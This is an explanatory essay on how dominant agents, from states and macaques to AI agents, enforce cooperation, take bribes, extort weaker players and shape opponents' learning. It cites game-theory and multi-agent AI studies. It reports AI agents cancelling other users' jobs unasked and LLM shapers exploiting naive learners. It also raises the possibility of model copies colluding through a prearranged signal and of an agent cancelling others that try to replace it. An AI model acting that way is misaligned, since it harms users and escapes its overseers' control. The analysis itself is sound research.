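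Because AI agents can be copied, their dominance can be less stable than a state's in some ways and more extreme in others. Britain kept its lead for decades because no other country could copy it. If a dominant agent's advantage is skill that comes from a model anyone can rent, the owners of weaker agents can rent it too, and the gap may close within hours. But if its advantage is resources, its owner can run thousands of copies of it, which no state can do. Copying also makes destruction less permanent. The people Athens killed at Melos could not be brought back, but an owner can restart a deleted agent from a saved version and may lose only the work since the last save.

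The main obstacle to learning from history is that no one can rerun it without the dominant state. With AI agents, a researcher can remove the strongest from a population and run it again from the same starting point as often as the budget allows. The weaker agents' results in those runs are the baseline for judging whether the strongest one helped or harmed them. For the cities of the Delian League, historians have to guess at that baseline from what happened before Athens became strong and after its defeat.

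## The strongest agent as enforcer of cooperation

A dominant agent can also help a group by making the other members contribute their share. Gowa counted enforcement as a public good because everyone benefits when a free rider starts contributing, no matter who applied the pressure. The enforcer needs an advantage in force that lets it hurt free riders at little loss to itself. It doesn't need to be rich or have an unusually large stake in what the group produces.

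### The price of punishing

Suppose four agents in a public goods game start with 10 each, and every unit in the pool pays 0.4 to each agent. Each agent ends with 16 if all contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. An agent that keeps its 10 loses only 4 in returns, so it gains 6 by free riding and will keep doing so unless it expects a fine of more than 6.

Suppose a punisher can spend 1 to reduce the free rider's payoff by $k$, and a fine of about 6 makes the free rider contribute in the next round. Each of the other three agents then gains 4. If $k$ is 1, the punisher must spend 6 to impose the fine, so no agent will do it alone, even though the three would gain 12 in total. Social scientists call this the second-order free rider problem, because agents that won't contribute to a public good won't contribute to punishing free riders either. But if one agent has a $k$ of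 3, it spends only 2 to impose the same fine. It gains 2 on net, and the two bystanders gain 4 each without spending anything. The group is then privileged in Olson's sense, although every member has the same stake in the pool.

More generally, let $c$ be the amount the free rider withholds, $m$ the return to each agent on a unit in the pool, and $T$ the number of rounds of contributions that one fine secures. The fine has to be about $(1-m)c$, so a lone punisher profits if

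$$Tmc > \frac{(1-m)c}{k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > \frac{1-m}{Tm}$$

In the example, $k$ must exceed 1.5 if the free rider reforms for one round, but only 0.5 if it reforms for three. A longer-lasting effect can therefore make up for weaker force. But several agents may then be able to afford to impose the fine, and each may wait for another to do so.

The punisher can profit even when the group loses. With a $k$ of 3, the fine and the cost of imposing it destroy 8 in total, while each extra round of contributions from the free rider adds 6. The group therefore gains only if the free rider contributes for at least two rounds. A strong agent can avoid most of this loss if the others believe its threats, because it then rarely has to impose the fine.

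### Taking the police away from a group of monkeys

Biologists have observed a group with and without its strongest enforcers. *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (Flack, de Waal and Krakauer, 2005) describes a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. In this monkey species, some animals police fights by stepping in without taking sides. The 48 adults and near-adults policed fights 447 times and succeeded 189 times. Three males and the highest-ranking female accounted for nearly three quarters of the successes, averaging 34.5 each.

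The animals differed clearly in $k$. Powerful ones stopped fights at little risk to themselves, while weaker ones that tried were less effective and attracted more aggression. Helping relatives can't explain much of the policing, because 98.5% of the top four's interventions were in fights between animals unrelated to them. Flack and colleagues suggest that policing may emerge only in societies where a few members are far more powerful than the rest.

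In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006), Flack, Girvan and colleagues removed three of the group's four adult males for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days over twenty weeks. Without them, the remaining animals groomed and played with fewer partners and kept more to cliques. Having three fewer partners available does not explain this change, because the researchers excluded the males' data from the ordinary days they used for comparison. The group also became more aggressive and reconciled less. No other animal took over the policing, and removing a low-ranking female had no comparable effect.

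This is good evidence that the males provided something the others used. However, it comes from one group, and ten hours is a short time to find a replacement. The monkeys had arranged their social lives around the police, as Germany had arranged its finances around American loans. A group that had never had such powerful males might have found another way to limit its fights, and the experiment doesn't quite measure that baseline.

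### Unequal power to punish

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, varied people's power to punish each other. Participants played a public goods game in groups of four and could then pay to punish other members. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1, but in some groups one member's points reduced the target's earnings by more than the other three members' points did. The study compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones, controlling for average effectiveness. For example, a group with an average of 3 could have four members at 3, or one at 6 and three at 2.

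Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons to expect that a strong member could either help or hurt cooperation. A strong member might discipline free riders without help, and everyone would know whose job it was. But a strong member also has less to fear from the others, so it might free ride and set a bad example. The group would also depend heavily on whether that one person was willing to punish.

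Overall, unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones and were just as efficient. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, but Nikiforakis and colleagues found that the strong punished more and still earned more. If total earnings were similar and the strong took more, the weak must on average have earned somewhat less than members of equal groups. Dominance therefore looks slightly bad for the weak, but only compared with a group in which everyone could punish fairly well. We can infer little from this about weak agents that couldn't police each other at all.

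People also seem to expect the strongest member to do the punishing. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that groups left punishment to their strongest member without discussing it, even when that member lost money by punishing. These groups provided a cooperative environment more efficiently than groups of equals. The arithmetic of $k$ can't fully explain these results, since a self-interested punisher would have refused the loss. Having an obvious candidate apparently helps because the others don't have to wonder who will act.

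Giving one party all the power to punish doesn't always raise cooperation, and even an enforcer with overwhelming force has to know who is free riding. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports an experiment in which information about contributions was unreliable. A monopoly on punishment ended the perverse punishment of people who had cooperated, but cooperation didn't increase.

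In the privileged groups that Reuben and Riedl studied, all members could punish at the same price, and the member with the largest stake in the pool collected most of the gain. A strong enforcer with an ordinary stake has to share the gain more evenly, unless it finds another way to benefit from enforcement.

### Monitors chosen by vote and by lot

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman studied enforcers whose power came entirely from their position. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes their experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. The farmers played a public goods game in which the organisers typically doubled the contributions and divided them among the whole group. In some sessions, only one person could punish, and the group chose that person either by lottery or by vote.

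*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) reports that central punishment increased cooperation among farmers, and that they cooperated significantly more when the monitor was elected. Washington Monthly's *How Politics Can Make People Cooperate* (2013) adds that the same people also cooperated more in their actual farming organisations when they considered the leadership legitimate. The second finding is only a correlation, and successful cooperation may itself make leaders seem legitimate.

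An election could help because voters choose better monitors, or because people comply more willingly with someone they chose. Baldassarri and Grossman emphasise the second explanation, legitimacy. If they are right, a dominant agent that imposes itself may have to punish more than an elected one to get the same contributions.

Group members can also create an enforcer by giving someone their own power. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their ability to punish to others. Groups failed to overcome free riding when all players had equal power to punish, but they sustained cooperation when they could transfer that power. People who already contributed but didn't like punishing created the power gap by giving their power to others who were willing to use it for the group.

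### When the enforcer sells exemptions

An agent strong enough to make free riders contribute by punishing them can also demand payment for not punishing them. In the example, a free rider is 6 better off keeping its 10 than contributing it, while the enforcer would gain only 4 from that contribution. Any payment between 4 and 6 therefore leaves both better off than if the free rider had contributed, at the expense of the other two agents.

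Suppose that the enforcer has a $k$ of 3, that everyone believes its threats, and that its price for an exemption is 5.

| What the enforcer does | Enforcer gets | Each other agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody contributes | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Makes everyone contribute and does so itself | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Makes the others contribute but keeps its own 10 | 22 | 12 | 58 |
| Keeps its own 10 and sells everyone an exemption | 25 | 5 | 40 |

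An enforcer that exempts only itself still leaves each of the other three agents with 12, the same as they would get by cooperating without it. If it sells exemptions, each of them willingly buys one, because an agent that pays 5 while the other two contribute gets 13 instead of 12, and paying is the better choice whatever the others do. The sales destroy the public good and leave the three with half of what they would have had if nobody had contributed or paid. This is predation by the definitions used here, even though the enforcer never has to impose a fine.

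Such a deal can't leave both sides better off when $m$ is 0.5 or more, because the enforcer's own return from a contribution is then at least as large as what the free rider saves by not contributing. The enforcer therefore gains nothing by taking a bribe instead of the contribution. Similarly, Olson's ruler taxes less when he owns part of the economy.

Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, tested what people do when the person with the power to punish can take bribes. Contributions to the public good fell by 25%. Giving leaders more power reduced contributions further, whereas it usually increases them when leaders can't take bribes. According to Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*, leaders whose punishments did more damage were about twice as likely to accept bribes. A high $k$ reduces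 the resources an agent needs both to enforce cooperation honestly and to threaten others.

In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes corruption as a conflict between cooperation at different scales. A free rider who bribes the enforcer is cooperating with it, to the detriment of the rest of the group. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that anti-corruption measures such as transparency worked under some conditions, but could reduce contributions even further when leaders were weak and the public good had a low return.

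How the enforcer is paid also matters. The review *Punishment* cites an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which leaders' punishment promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from the punishments. In both experiments, enforcement became a source of private gain once the enforcer's income depended on its dealings with the people it was supposed to discipline. An AI agent would have a reason to find violations if it were paid for each one, or to overlook them if it could accept side payments.

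An enforcer might also demand payment from agents that have contributed in full. In the experiment in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) separate this danger from bribery by varying both whether an official can take bribes and whether the rules protect high contributors from punishment. A ban on bribes alone would still let an enforcer punish a contributor it disliked.

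### Appointed leaders among AI agents

Experiments with AI agents have so far produced more evidence about leadership than about punishment. In *Worse Together*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents that served different users but shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

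This went badly with the computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent managing their overnight jobs, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers wanted a total of 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces) from a budget of 100 million. One needed results for an executive meeting on Monday, while another could wait until Friday. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

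Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a leader with no jobs of its own, and told it to put the budget where it would do the most good. Some versions of the leader had sole control over the jobs, while others could only advise, although the users told their agents to follow the leader's decisions. Every version improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the single agent, because it was told only to do its best for everyone.

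The leader was appointed and apparently ran on the same model as the agents it led, so its success isn't evidence that a more capable agent would lead well. It also wasn't really an enforcer. It was instructed to rank by value and never to shift resources because an agent had been cooperative or responsive, so it was not allowed to use the budget to reward or punish agents. Its main contribution was probably deciding which jobs mattered most, a task no other agent had taken on.

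A leader made less difference elsewhere, and better information sometimes helped more. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader. When the researchers reran group orders and bookings that had gone wrong, letting only a leader check out fixed 47% of the Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for simply trying again. Making agents read their messages before checking out fixed 73%.

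Appointing one agent to a role can help even when no agent has extra power. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) examined why agents that behave safely alone may fail to do so in teams, and found that much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they noticed. Making one agent responsible for safety restored the team's safety to the level of a single agent, while having agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably do so. Diekmann and Przepiorka found a similar benefit in having an obvious punisher.

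In the study of the shared computing budget, some agents also acted as enforcers without being asked. The software let any agent cancel any other agent's jobs and recorded who had done it. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs without agreement or warning between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such cancellations usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. The group may therefore have gained while particular users lost work that nobody had asked them to give up.

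In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents harvest a shared resource that grows back, and let any agent pay to punish another for taking too much. They found that punishment and learning from successful peers could produce cooperation with several models. None of these studies gave a single AI agent the sole power to fine the others, as in the Ugandan experiment, or let it take bribes. The agents' uninvited takeovers suggest that how an agent would use that power depends heavily on the model.

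### Authority that is granted and power that is held

An enforcer has granted authority if the other agents, or their owners, gave it that authority and can take it back. It merely holds power if it can punish them whether or not they agree. The same action can be an example of either. An appointed leader that cancels a job uses authority the users have accepted for the night, but another user's agent that cancels the job because the software allows it uses power that nobody gave it for that purpose.

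An enforcer can take less when the other agents granted its power and can withdraw it. In the example, agents that can dismiss the enforcer without loss would do so rather than give it 5 each and end with 5, because they would have 10 without it. A granted enforcer could still extract something by keeping its own 10 and leaving the others with 12, but it couldn't push them below 10 for long. An enforcer that merely holds power has only its own stake in the public good as a reason to limit what it takes.

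People don't hand over the power to punish unconditionally. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between institutions with and without a central punisher. They also varied how well players could observe each other's contributions, because this may affect whether people are willing to delegate. Contracts and mediators can sometimes make delegation unnecessary.

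Real enforcers are often harder to classify. Flack and colleagues measured a macaque's power by how often others bared their teeth to it in submission and how evenly those signals were spread across the group. They counted only signals given in peaceful moments. The males' authority therefore rested on a kind of agreement about who would win a fight, but the others could not vote to remove them.

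Authority that others grant can also become power that they can't take back. Athens's allies agreed to its leadership and then paid for the navy that stopped them from leaving. An AI agent with permission to cancel other agents' jobs could cancel the jobs of any agent that tried to have it replaced. Its authority remains a grant only if somebody else, such as the owner of the shared machine, can revoke that permission without its cooperation.

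## How a cleverer player exploits a simpler one in repeated games

An agent can exploit another by predicting its reactions better, even without authority over it, greater resources or the means to harm it by force. Game theorists usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but players who expect many more rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

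*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed how one player can impose an unfair split on the other, even though both have the same moves and payoffs. Researchers had generally assumed that neither player could do this.

### How an extortion strategy works

An extortion strategy guarantees that its user's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. If $x$ is the extortioner's average payoff, $y$ is the opponent's and $\chi$ is the multiple, then

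$$x - 1 = \chi\,(y - 1)$$

whatever the opponent does. The extortioner only has to remember the last round. Its strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone.

Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, but there is a simpler argument. Let $v_{CD}$ be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates and the opponent defects, let $p_{CD}$ be the extortioner's probability of cooperating after such a round, and define the other symbols in the same way. Over a long game, the extortioner cooperates equally often whether we start counting from the first round or the second, so

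$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0$$

The opponent can influence the shares, but this sum is always zero. The extortioner therefore chooses its probabilities so that the number multiplying each share is proportional to $(x-1) - \chi(y-1)$ for that kind of round. This quantity must then average zero, which is the rule the extortioner wanted to enforce. With a multiple of 3, the numbers are as follows.

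| What happened last round | $(x-1) - 3(y-1)$ | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the middle column by 26, or any other number that is at least 13, gives the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating relative to repeating its own last move. Like tit-for-tat, the extortioner usually cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after mutual defection. When only the opponent cooperated, tit-for-tat always cooperates next, but the extortioner, with a divisor of 26, does so only about a quarter of the time. With the same divisor, it cooperates again half the time after being the only one to cooperate, which tit-for-tat never does.

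The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and gets about 3.73, while the opponent gets 1.91. Their total is 5.64, less than the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. With a higher multiple, the extortioner would get more from an opponent that always cooperates, but never more than 4.33, and the opponent would have less reason to cooperate.

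Press and Dyson simulated opponents that didn't think about the extortioner and kept making small changes that raised their own payoffs. With a multiple of 5, all of them ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A longer memory wouldn't have helped them, because against an extortioner that remembers one round, any long-memory strategy does exactly as well as some one-round strategy.

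An opponent that understands it is being extorted can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demand. But refusing is futile if, as Press and Dyson point out, the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not reconsider it. Extortion therefore depends on commitment as well as skill. Finding the strategy's four probabilities takes some skill, but a crude program that can't deviate from them could extort a far more intelligent opponent that is able to adapt.

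### Is this extraction or predation?

The victim's 1.91 is nearly twice the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. If the two players would otherwise have been stuck defecting, the extortioner has taken an outsized share of a gain it made possible, which is extraction. But if the victim would otherwise have played with a tit-for-tat player, it would have got 3, and the extortioner is a predator. The baseline thus depends on who would have taken the extortioner's place. Simple learning programs usually end up defecting against each other, so for them a baseline of 1 is more realistic than 3.

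No strategy can push a competent opponent below an average of 1 per round, because a player that always defects gets either 1 or 5 in every round. A victim that ends up with less has made a mistake, such as continuing to cooperate after cooperation has stopped benefiting it.

### Why extortion tends to die out

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each enforces a multiple of 3, then $x-1$ must be three times $y-1$ and $y-1$ must be three times $x-1$, which is possible only if both get 1.

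Suppose everyone in a large population plays everyone else, and successful strategies spread. Extortioners with a multiple of 3 can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but they stop spreading once they make up four ninths of it. At that point everyone averages about 2.52, down from 3. Extortioners can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat equalises the two players' payoffs, so an extortioner facing it gets 1, while tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other.

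Adami and Hintze concluded in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that extortion is not evolutionarily stable and gives way to less coercive strategies. Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) that evolution favours generous strategies. Like extortion, these enforce a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, but the generous player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Two generous players each get the full mutual cooperation payoff of 3.

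These results are less reassuring about a single dominant agent. Extortion fails in evolving populations largely because extortioners meet each other, and a lone dominant agent never meets its equal. Two exceptions also resemble the case of a dominant agent. Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion can succeed in very small populations. Adami and Hintze found that it can be stable if extortioners recognise each other, since they can then cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. Copies of one AI model could probably recognise each other by a prearranged signal.

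Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found another exception in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). Extortion fares much better when the two players belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, because a host's success then depends on its dealings with microbes, not other hosts. Strong and weak AI models could form separate populations in this sense if the strong ones mostly deal with weak ones and their developers keep whichever versions earn the most.

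### People who refuse to cooperate with extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Against all four programs, they could earn the most by always cooperating.

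The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, as the theory implies. But those students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds, while students facing generous programs cooperated in 67.7%. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

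An extortioner's own strategy makes it easy to punish. If it enforces a multiple of 3, it loses 3 for every 1 its victim gives up, and a greedier extortioner loses even more. In the experiment, students who cooperated less with the more extortionate program reduced its payoff by about 2.6 times what they lost themselves. That is a fairly high $k$ compared with the enforcement examples.

However, people don't always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation pays. One explanation is that people punish unfairness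 when they think it might change someone's behaviour, and see no point in punishing a machine. Agents may be easier to extort than the people in this experiment if they are openly software and their owners care only about the payoff.

Extortioners may also persist despite punishment if they care about winning. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners could earn a bonus for outscoring their partners. When partners resisted, the extortioners earned less from the game itself, but the bonus made up for it, and some partners eventually gave up resisting. A developer who rewards an AI agent for beating others, instead of for its own total, would give it much the same incentive.

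D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort without prompting. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

A gap in power can make extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 people could replace a partner they were unhappy with, and 13 of them became extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while those who didn't extort and their partners each earned 22.1. Because the extortioners could replace their partners, the result is not about skill alone, but a strategically skilled agent could use the same advantage.

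### Rules that make fairness pay

The students resisted because they disliked unfairness, but a program can resist by following a fixed rule. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified strategies they call unbending. Against a player that sticks to one, an extortioner earns less the higher the multiple it demands, so it does best by lowering the multiple to 1, which splits the gains equally.

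Some generous strategies are unbending. For example, suppose that the defender's strategy guarantees that it falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner does:

$$3 - y = 2\,(3 - x)$$

The extortioner still enforces its own rule, so the payoffs have to satisfy both equations, which gives $x = (4\chi-1)/(2\chi-1)$.

| Multiple demanded | Extortioner and full cooperator | Extortioner and unbending player |
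|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 and 1.31 | 2.05 and 1.11 |

The unbending player never earns more than the extortioner in this table, and it would earn more by giving in to any fixed demand above 1. It gains only if its opponent notices that greed doesn't raise its own payoff and adjusts. Both players are therefore trying to make the other adapt. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds, and found that unbending players could bring about fairness even when they learned quickly, provided they stayed somewhat unbending.

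Extortion also depends on the game's payoffs. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator loses so much that the pair's total is lower than under mutual defection. Extortion can then hurt the extortioner, because its rule fixes the ratio of losses as well as gains. Chen and Fu give an example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, where mutual defection gives each player 0. An extortioner whose rule sets its gains and losses at twice its opponent's meets a player that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. By their formula, the extortioner averages −0.45 and its opponent −0.23.

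A weak agent can discipline a far more capable one with a rule based on just the previous round. This works only if the dominant agent cares about its own payoff and is willing to change. In practice, the weak agent may also find it hard to tell what counts as a defection.

### Learners that anticipate other learners

Extortion strategies are fixed, whereas many AI systems learn as they play. A naive learner changes its strategy in whatever direction would currently raise its own payoff, as if the other player's strategy will stay the same. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a learner, known as LOLA, that takes the other player's learning into account. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that determine the two players' strategies and $V_1$ is the first player's expected payoff, a naive learner tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,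 \theta_2)$. LOLA tries to increase

$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the next change it expects the other player to make. That change depends on how LOLA is playing now. If LOLA rewards cooperation, for example, the other player can raise its own payoff by cooperating more, which helps LOLA too.

Opponent shaping means training one player to influence how another learns. LOLA does this, but it looks only one step ahead and assumes that the other player is naive. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed both restrictions in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their learner, M-FOS, treats an entire game as a single move in a longer game. After each game, it takes both players' strategies as input and chooses its own strategy for the next. It is trained to earn as much as possible over 100 games, and it learns by trial and error how its opponent's learning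 responds.

The table combines results from the two papers, with 3 added to every payoff so that mutual defection is worth 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

| Pairing | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | 1.72 | 1.46 | 3.18 |
| Two LOLA learners | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 | 3.35 |
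| M-FOS and a LOLA learner | 2.27 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Two M-FOS learners | 1.99 | 1.99 | 3.98 |

A naive learner earns more against LOLA than against another naive learner, even though LOLA takes the larger share. It earns less against M-FOS, although the pair's total payoff is about two thirds higher than that of two naive learners. M-FOS is therefore a predator if the alternative is a second naive learner.

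M-FOS can push a naive learner's score below 1 because the learner adjusts too slowly. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between defecting and something like extortion, so the learner is always responding to a strategy that M-FOS has just abandoned. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next strategy and compute the best reply. M-FOS still scored 2.29 by approximating an extortion strategy, so a faster learner can still be exploited, though in a different way.

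Foerster and colleagues found that looking a further step ahead didn't help a learner exploit LOLA, but they warned that broader search methods might. M-FOS, one such method, later did exploit LOLA, so a player that can exploit simpler ones can still be exploited by a more sophisticated one.

### Opponent shaping with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, reproduced this kind of exploitation with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had updated several times, and aimed to maximise its total payoff over that whole period. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, but this alone doesn't explain its success, because giving a naive learner a similar count within each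 game still led to mutual defection.

Two naive learners playing each other got 1.00 each, while a shaper playing a naive learner got 3.96 and left it with 0.10. An extortion strategy could have got no more than 3.67 against an opponent that insisted on at least 1. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. This is a clear case of predation because the opponent lost nine tenths of its payoff, even though the pair's total roughly doubled from 2.00 to 4.06.

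The same technique can help the weaker player. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can play safe and hunt a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners averaged payoffs of 1.30 each, mostly because they hunted hares, while a shaper and a naive learner playing together got 3.96 each. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, the naive learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Whether the shaper exploited or helped its opponent depended on the shaper's own rewards.

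The experiment was limited to one small model that could reply only with a single token, and the victim's parameters kept changing in response to the games, which doesn't happen to most deployed agents during a negotiation. But language models can adapt in other ways. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played fixed opponents without special training to exploit them. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers estimated what kind of opponent the model thought it faced. In one example, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified an opponent that always cooperated.

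A model can also become exploitative without anyone intending it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several language models to maximise their own rewards in three social dilemmas, including one in which they exchanged messages before dividing coins. All of the models became greedy. The trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, because it was too cooperative when run with little reasoning. An agent with greater general capability therefore isn't necessarily better at strategy, and may be easy to exploit even if it is dominant.

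Piche and colleagues then used a training method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent has recently been doing well and to stop when it has been doing badly. The trained agents cooperated with each other and punished greed. When a naive learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these agents, the learner came to cooperate with the copy instead of exploiting it. The trained agent's behavior resembles an unbending strategy, except that the agent learned it from experience and could apply it in games that involve conversation.

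### Why equals cooperate and unequals don't

M-FOS exploits naive learners but cooperates with other M-FOS agents, even though it learns only to maximize its own payoff. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) traced how this can happen. They first trained an agent against many randomly chosen simple strategies, until it could work out within a game what its opponent was doing and adapt. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, rewarding its opponent just enough to make it cooperate more. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative.

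An extortioner rewards its opponent for cooperating. When two extortioners meet and both can adapt, each benefits from cooperating a little more, so their cooperation grows. Two extortioners with fixed strategies can't adapt this way, which is why Press and Dyson's formulas give them a payoff of 1 each. A frozen learner responds to an extortioner's incentives but isn't trained to create its own, so only the learner, the weaker player, is under pressure to cooperate more.

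Weis and colleagues also trained agents that played half their games against each other and half against simple strategies, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that were told who their opponent was, or that never met the simple strategies, ended up defecting. They didn't need to adapt within a game, so their opponents couldn't influence them in the way that had made cooperation possible. A dominant agent that the others can't influence lacks the same reason to cooperate with them.

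Equally skilled agents can still do each other serious damage if each treats the other as a simpler one. In the game of chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but if both drive straight, they crash and each scores −100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA usually drove straight early on to make its opponent swerve. A naive learner gave way, and LOLA averaged 0.94 against it. Two LOLA learners playing each other both acted as if the other would give way, and averaged −85.96. M-FOS, which had trained against copies of itself as well as naive learners, averaged −0.01 when playing itself.

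## Strong AI agents bargaining with weak ones

Extortion strategies and trained shapers exploit simpler players in games with two moves and fixed payoffs. AI agents that trade on people's behalf usually have more freedom, because they can exchange messages and offers until they agree or give up. Researchers have run many thousands of such negotiations between language models of unequal strategic skill, mostly without giving the stronger side extra money or force.

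For *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with an unusually wide range of models (over 30). The agents divided up a set of items (item allocation), settled the terms of an accord (treaty bargaining) or decided which common projects to fund (participatory budgeting). The researchers varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how strongly they were competing.

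The study measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The rating reflects how much people like a model's answers in general, so it could easily have been unrelated to bargaining.

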